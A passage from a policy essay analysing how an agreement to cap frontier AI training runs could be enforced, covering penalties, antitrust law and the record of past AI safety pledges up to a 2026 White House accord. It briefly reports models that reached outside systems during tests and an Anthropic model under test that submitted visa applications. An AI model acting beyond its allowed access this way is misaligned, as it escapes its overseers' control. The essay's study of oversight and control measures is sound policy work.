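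If racing while the others hold back is worth 4 instead of 1, perhaps because the winner could take most of the market, the clause still makes signing safe but no longer ensures that firms comply. Once the cap is in force, a firm that trusts its rivals completely gets 2 by holding back and 4 by racing. All the firms therefore sign and then race, and each gets 0.

Only a penalty can fix this. Racing is now worth 4p − qL, where qL is the expected penalty, so the firm holds back if

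5p − 3 ≥ 4p − qL, so qL ≥ 3 − p

An expected penalty of $2 billion is enough to make the firm comply if it is certain that its rivals will (p = 1), but the penalty has to be $3 billion if the firm is certain that at least one won't (p = 0). An expected penalty of $3 billion is therefore enough whatever the firm believes about its rivals. If there is a 50% chance that a violation will be detected and acted on, the firm must stand to lose $6 billion.

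Whether an agreement takes effect also depends on whose participation it requires. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Several, including the United States and China, never have, and any one of them can block it. The Kyoto Protocol required at least 55 countries that together produced 55% of industrialised countries' emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization.

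A training-run agreement would face the same trade-off. If it takes effect only once every developer that could plausibly race has signed, any one of them can block it or demand concessions for joining. If it leaves one out, that firm might overtake the members while they hold back. Drafters could have a modest cap take effect once the five largest developers have signed, and a stricter one when the next five join.

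### When joint restraint looks like a cartel

A minimum-participation clause also creates a legal problem, because each firm openly promises to limit what it produces if its rivals do the same. Competition law exists largely to prevent such bargains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", and mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote.

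In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat agreements that only fix prices or restrict output as illegal regardless of their benefits. If a restraint is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits against its harms. The law firm thinks a court could treat a pacing agreement as a simple restriction on output, in which case a safety justification is unlikely to save it. A promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each AI firm setting its own timetable, would be much safer legally, but it would not limit training runs.

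American lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, and that the developers have hurt their own case by talking about slowing down. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, replies that preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports both views. Lawrence's argument seems sensible as economics, but a developer that relied on it would risk a judge rejecting it.

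Later in September, four AI subscribers filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this reduces what subscribers get for their money, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The case may fail, since public statements of support for an essay are weak evidence of an agreement. A signed contract with a cap would be much stronger evidence, and successful plaintiffs in American antitrust cases recover three times their losses.

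US officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect leading companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. His department was considering new guidance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which quotes both men, points to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. But according to the article, similar guidance probably wouldn't cover an agreement about the pace of development. Guidance also wouldn't prevent private lawsuits.

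Congress has considered going further. Earlier in 2026 senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Neither appears to have become law. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

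The White House Accord does not protect its signatories from antitrust law, although they agreed in it to meet regularly and set safety standards. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. A developer would need a statute to get that protection.

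European authorities have been no more receptive. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's equivalent of the Sherman Act, may permit carefully structured talks on common safety standards if they do not keep newcomers out, but distinguishes these from coordination to limit output. In September the EU's competition chief argued that competition in AI reduces risk (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond legal standards. A shared AI safety standard should therefore be a minimum that any firm is free to exceed.

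Article 101 allows an agreement that restricts competition if its benefits outweigh the harm, consumers get a fair share of them, the restrictions are indispensable and competition remains. There appears to be no special exemption for AI developers. But the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow agreements whose only purpose is to comply with a sufficiently precise requirement in a binding international treaty. The Commission wrote this provision for sustainability agreements, such as a joint refusal to use child labour, so it's unclear whether it would cover a compute cap.

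The simplest solution is for governments to impose the cap on training runs by statute, so that developers don't need to agree anything with their rivals. Firms that want to act before governments do could each sign a separate contract with an international body, but this may not protect them from antitrust liability if each contract depends on the others. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had each accepted the same proposal from a cinema chain, knowing that the chain had made it to all of them. Conditional contracts would therefore probably still need a statutory exemption. It should cover only the cap and the information needed to verify it, and let any new developer join on the same terms.

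### Developers outside the agreement

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, doubts that an agreement to slow AI is realistic because "there will always be someone" who wants to accelerate (Diario de Ibiza, *Europa ve "poco realista" la propuesta de Anthropic de un acuerdo global*, 2026). For the leading American firms, that rival is usually a Chinese developer. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A September report from Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. If that is right, a cap that held back only American firms for a year would probably end their lead. Chinese developers have made their own safety pledges, but these don't oblige them to match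 an American cap.

*Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, addresses a similar problem. Every country benefits when others cut their emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to them. Nordhaus proposed a club whose members adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, voluntary coalitions without penalties achieved very little. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to sustain a large club. At $100 a tonne, participation was much lower even with tariffs of up to 10%, so a club with stricter terms needs stronger penalties for staying outside.

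In the earlier example, an outsider that races while the members hold back gets 4, but would get 2 if it joined and complied. As a rough guide, then, exclusion must reduce the value of racing by more than half to make joining the better choice. A tariff of a few per cent would be far too small, and would barely affect a developer that sells mainly at home or gives its models away. Losing access to advanced chips might be enough, which is why both Belfield and MIRI would deny chips to countries that stay out.

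This threat is weaker against China than against most countries. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips there since 2022, so it can't threaten to cut them off. China is also developing its own chips, and a permanent ban gives it more reason to do so. To attract Chinese developers, a club would probably have to offer them chips for joining, but the American developers calling for restraint do not favour this. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and OpenAI reportedly supports a push in Congress to tighten them. Those positions may be reasonable on security grounds, but they remove the most obvious reason for a Chinese developer to join.

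China Daily, a state newspaper, called the September proposals a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. If American firms and their allies write the terms and punish anyone who declines them, China has grounds to see the agreement as a trade weapon. It could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of the rare earths that many electronics makers need. Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to forbid retaliation against his club, but China would be unlikely to agree to that change for an AI club that excluded it.

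A less demanding limit would need smaller penalties and rewards. Amodei's September essay ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by joint testing of models before release and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage even under the speed limit. If so, a developer would also gain less by staying outside it than by staying outside a cap as low as MIRI's, which would leave an outsider free to train models that no member could match.

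If the club does offer computing power as a reward, it should rent out capacity instead of selling chips. A Chinese developer that bought 100,000 chips and then left the agreement would keep them. If the developer rented the same capacity in a member country's data centre, the centre's owner could cut off access on the day the developer gave notice.

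## Apply the tests to promises AI firms have already made

No AI firm appears to have promised a government that it will keep its training runs below a fixed size. But since 2023 many have made other safety promises to governments, and their record is the best available guide to how they might treat a training-run agreement. The same six questions apply to each promise:

1. Who owes the duty, and to whom?
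2. What did joining cost?
3. Can outsiders see a breach?
4. What does a breach cost?
5. Who can change the terms?
6. What happens if rivals stay out?

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated images and audio, report what their models could and couldn't do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple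 signed in July 2024.

Joining required very little of a company. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that never overtook GPT-4 had almost nothing to do. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither version created a penalty or assigned anyone to check compliance, and a company's obligations did not depend on who else signed. When Trump took office he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments, so they still stand even though his administration did not request them.

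In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments. One indicator is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

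The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. The averages for individual commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-generated images and sound | 92% | Half the companies made no models of this kind but received credit anyway |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
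| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero and none earned full marks |

The last figure is easy to check. Three indicators and 16 companies make 48 possible points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and Google and Amazon one each, for a total of eight. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which doesn't fit these scores.)

The first seven companies to sign did better, averaging 69% compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

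### What a score based on disclosure cannot show

A company that scored zero for protecting its weights may protect them badly, or may protect them well and keep the details secret to guard against theft. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing that it had.

A point can be misleading too, because it is usually based on the company's own account. A company may also earn a point for one helpful step despite a larger problem. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

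The scores also don't measure whether signing changed what companies did. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, but to sell a product, companies have to describe what it can do. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so they couldn't compare them with companies that hadn't signed. They recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months, explaining what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

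By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let it test their models. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements too, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By the same standard, the number of 2023 signatories with this point would rise from two to four. But xAI had never signed the 2023 commitments and agreed to testing at the same time as two companies that had, so the pledge was probably not the main reason they agreed.

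### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are the closest precedent for firms pledging restraint at an international meeting. Sixteen companies signed them at a Seoul summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them.

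The commitments also come closer to restricting training than the others here. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, as saying companies had agreed "to not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated".

The original signatories' records on publishing a framework were mixed:

| Companies | When they published a framework |
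|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Before the Seoul summit |
| Naver | Mid-2024 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit |
| xAI | A draft in February 2025 and a final version in August |
| IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Not on METR's 2025 list of companies with published frontier safety policies |

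Ten of the 16 had published a framework by the Paris deadline, and three of those had written theirs before making the promise. Some of the six in the last row may have published material that METR didn't count. The cluster of publications in February 2025 suggests that the deadline had an effect, since companies with no framework had little other reason to publish one that month.

xAI's draft applied only to future models that it was not yet developing, so it restricted nothing at the time. The company promised a revised version within three months, missed that date, and released Grok 4 in July 2025 before publishing the final framework. Neither the British government nor the organisers of the Paris summit had any procedure for dealing with this. A watchdog group and a few journalists noticed the missed deadline, and xAI suffered no obvious loss.

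A breach is harder to establish once a framework exists. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had earlier described the release as experimental, said it was honouring them. No one had the authority to decide whether Google had broken the commitments, so the dispute ended without a ruling.

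Some companies did act on their thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. This cost the company some money and inconvenienced some users, so the framework had a real effect. But the safeguards let Anthropic release the model. No signatory appears to have cancelled a training run because a threshold required it, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed accidents.

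The more serious weakness is that each company writes its own thresholds and can rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Neither company left the Seoul commitments or clearly broke them. A government that only counted signatures would have missed that both companies had weakened their promises.

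### Chinese companies' pledges

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them as an adversary would, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their models. The commitments resemble Western pledges in many respects, but do not include setting thresholds at which companies would stop developing a model.

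In January 2025, within weeks of making its pledge, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched some of the best American ones. The accompanying technical paper included little about safety testing. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version with a fuller account in September. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek broke its promise, because it may have tested the model without publishing the results, and the pledge set no date for publication. As with the American commitments, outsiders can't tell whether a company did the work privately or didn't do it.

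It is also hard to judge how much a company would suffer for breaking its pledge, because the alliance works closely with the Chinese government. Since 2023, Chinese law has required companies to register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. If officials wanted a company to keep its pledge, they could delay its next product without mentioning the pledge. Chinese firms may therefore have a stronger reason to comply than American ones, but only as long as Beijing wants them to. Useful evidence for a foreign government would be a public statement from Beijing that it will enforce the commitments, or a case in which it has enforced them even though doing so hurt a leading company.

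Zhipu AI had also signed in Seoul, so Chinese and Western firms can sign the same promises. But a firm that signs two vague texts has not necessarily accepted a common limit.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is backed by a law, unlike the other promises. The AI Act already binds every company that sells such models in Europe, and the code sets out one way to comply. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models, generally those above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Signatories must keep a safety framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

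If a company signs the code, the regulator will mainly check whether it follows the code, which makes their relationship more predictable. A company that refuses has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act, and can expect more questions. Signing therefore adds less work than it seems to, because the company would have to do much of that work anyway.

The leading developers made different choices:

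| Choice | Companies | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and about twenty others | Varied; Google signed but feared the code could slow AI in Europe |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI | It objected to other parts, especially on copyright |
| Refused | Meta | It said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act |

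Whether a firm signed the code has been a poor predictor of its conduct so far. Before the code existed, Wang and colleagues gave the same score to Meta, which later refused to sign, and Amazon, which later signed in full. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Meta, despite having refused to sign, made a similar disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

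xAI's record is the most interesting because it points both ways. The company published its overdue Seoul framework about three weeks after it signed the safety chapter. The code may have prompted this, but the Act's own duties for new models had also just taken effect. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation after people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. It acted under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, so the case says little about whether xAI kept to the code.

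One refusal and one partial signature are too little evidence for a firm conclusion. The Commission could not fine these companies until August 2026, and much of what they send to the AI Office is confidential. Both decisions probably reflect the legal risks that worried each company more than how cautiously it trains its models. Meta is still subject to the Act even though it refused to sign the code. This is the code's main advantage for a drafter, because a company that declines the code or withdraws from it can escape the underlying law only by giving up the European market.

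### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed a two-page document at the White House. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one.

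Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently;
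- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The controls apply during training, which makes the accord more relevant to large runs than the 2023 commitments were, but it doesn't limit a run's size or timing, or require a company to stop one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." For now, the signatories have only promised to comply, though The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a clause acknowledging that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

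Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of the models, but left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission was odd because the FTC could act against a company that falsely told consumers it had an independent auditor. The FTC's chairman and the director of national intelligence now jointly head the White House task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

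The task force might punish a breach in other ways. It has told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). But the accord does not define a breach or link one to a penalty, so a company has to guess what the administration would do, and it may guess that a firm the president favours can safely miss a deadline.

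### How to judge the first deadlines

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed the accord's first dates. Because the White House did not define success, an assessor should decide what would count before the companies report their results:

| Milestone | Deadline | What would count as keeping it | What would count as missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The company names the auditor, describes its scope and access, and gives the team power to delay a run | It is still negotiating, or hires a firm that helped to design the controls |
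| Announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | A public document identifies the models covered, what triggers an alert and who must respond | The company repeats the accord's wording or tells only the White House |
| Hold a board committee review | 31 January 2027 | Directors who don't work for the company meet, see the auditor's findings and record what must change | No meeting takes place, or executives run it |
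| Put minimum standards for internal controls in place | 31 January 2027 | The standards are in force and specific enough for the auditor to find a failure | The company has a draft or a list of aims |

Some of the official wording is weaker than this. According to the White House statement that CNA quotes, the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January. A company whose committee didn't meet could say it had tried. An assessor should still record a miss, since a frontier developer can arrange a board meeting in eight weeks.

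The minimum standards are ambiguous too. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) calls them minimum standards for AI oversight, which sounds like one rule for the whole industry. But the White House's phrase was "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which could let each company write its own. Six companies could then meet the deadline with six different standards, and the least demanding would count as much as the strictest.

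The auditor milestone has a similar gap. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define independence or specify who is qualified. A company could hire an auditor, agree a scope that leaves out the main risks, and publish a favourable report. The problem Desai describes is real, although her firm sells this kind of audit and would benefit from stricter qualifications.

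Hiring an auditor is weak evidence of anything new at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both already have embedded evaluators. It will be stronger evidence about Google, Meta and xAI. Nvidia probably gives up the least by signing, because it mainly sells chips. Wang and colleagues criticised the 2023 commitments for setting the same terms for companies in very different businesses, and the accord has the same flaw.

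The internal team and the board committee matter only if they can overrule managers. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. A team in that position needs the power to stop a run. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors on the committee. An assessor should therefore ask whether each committee has ever delayed something the chief executive wanted.

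It is also unclear who will check compliance after January. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October with 120 days to do its work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. If the 120 days began then, they end on 12 February, less than two weeks after the last milestone. Unless the government extends or replaces the task force, the companies could let their standards lapse in March with no one in Washington responsible for checking.

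Even a company that planned to race could meet all four deadlines, because none of them requires it to give up a training run. Missing a deadline would be more informative than meeting one, because a company that breaks an easy promise while the president is watching is unlikely to keep a harder one that nobody is monitoring.

### How the promises compare

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Chinese pledges, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 |
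|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | 16 companies, morally | 20 companies, morally | 17 companies, morally | Signatories; the AI Act also binds companies that refuse | Six companies, morally |
| Cost of joining | Very low | Low: writing a framework | Very low | Moderate, but the Act requires much of the work anyway | Low: an auditor, a team and a committee |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Only if the company publishes enough | They can see a missing framework, but rarely a broken one | Rarely | The AI Office often can; the public mostly can't | They can see whether a company hires an auditor, but may not see the findings |
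| Cost of a breach | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Whatever Beijing decides | Closer scrutiny, and a fine if the company also broke the Act | Bad publicity, and perhaps trouble with the administration |
| Who can change the terms | Nobody maintains them | Each company rewrites its own framework | The alliance and its members | EU officials oversee revisions; a company can withdraw | The signatories and the White House |
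| If rivals stay out | The promise stands | The promise stands, but some companies loosened their frameworks | The promise stands | The Act still binds rivals that sell in Europe | The promise stands |
| Record so far | Average score of 54% | Ten of the first 16 had a framework by the deadline, one of them a draft | Too little public evidence | Signing predicted little | First deadlines on 31 December |

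The EU code comes closest to a believable commitment because a regulator can demand documents and impose fines. But none of the five promises, including the code, meets these conditions for a limit on training runs:

- **A limit that the company didn't choose.** Seoul's thresholds are the companies' own, and the EU's threshold doesn't forbid a run.
- **A complete list of clusters and runs.** None of the promises requires a company to give its auditor or regulator one.
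- **A claimant abroad.** No foreign government or international body can take a company to court or arbitration for breaking any of these promises.
- **A penalty as large as the gain.** Even the AI Act's maximum fine could be far too small.
- **Outside consent to changes.** A company can rewrite its Seoul framework or withdraw from the EU code without asking anyone who would be harmed by the change.
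- **The same limit for every leading rival.** No text binds the main American and Chinese developers to equal restraint, so each can still point to the other as a reason to continue.
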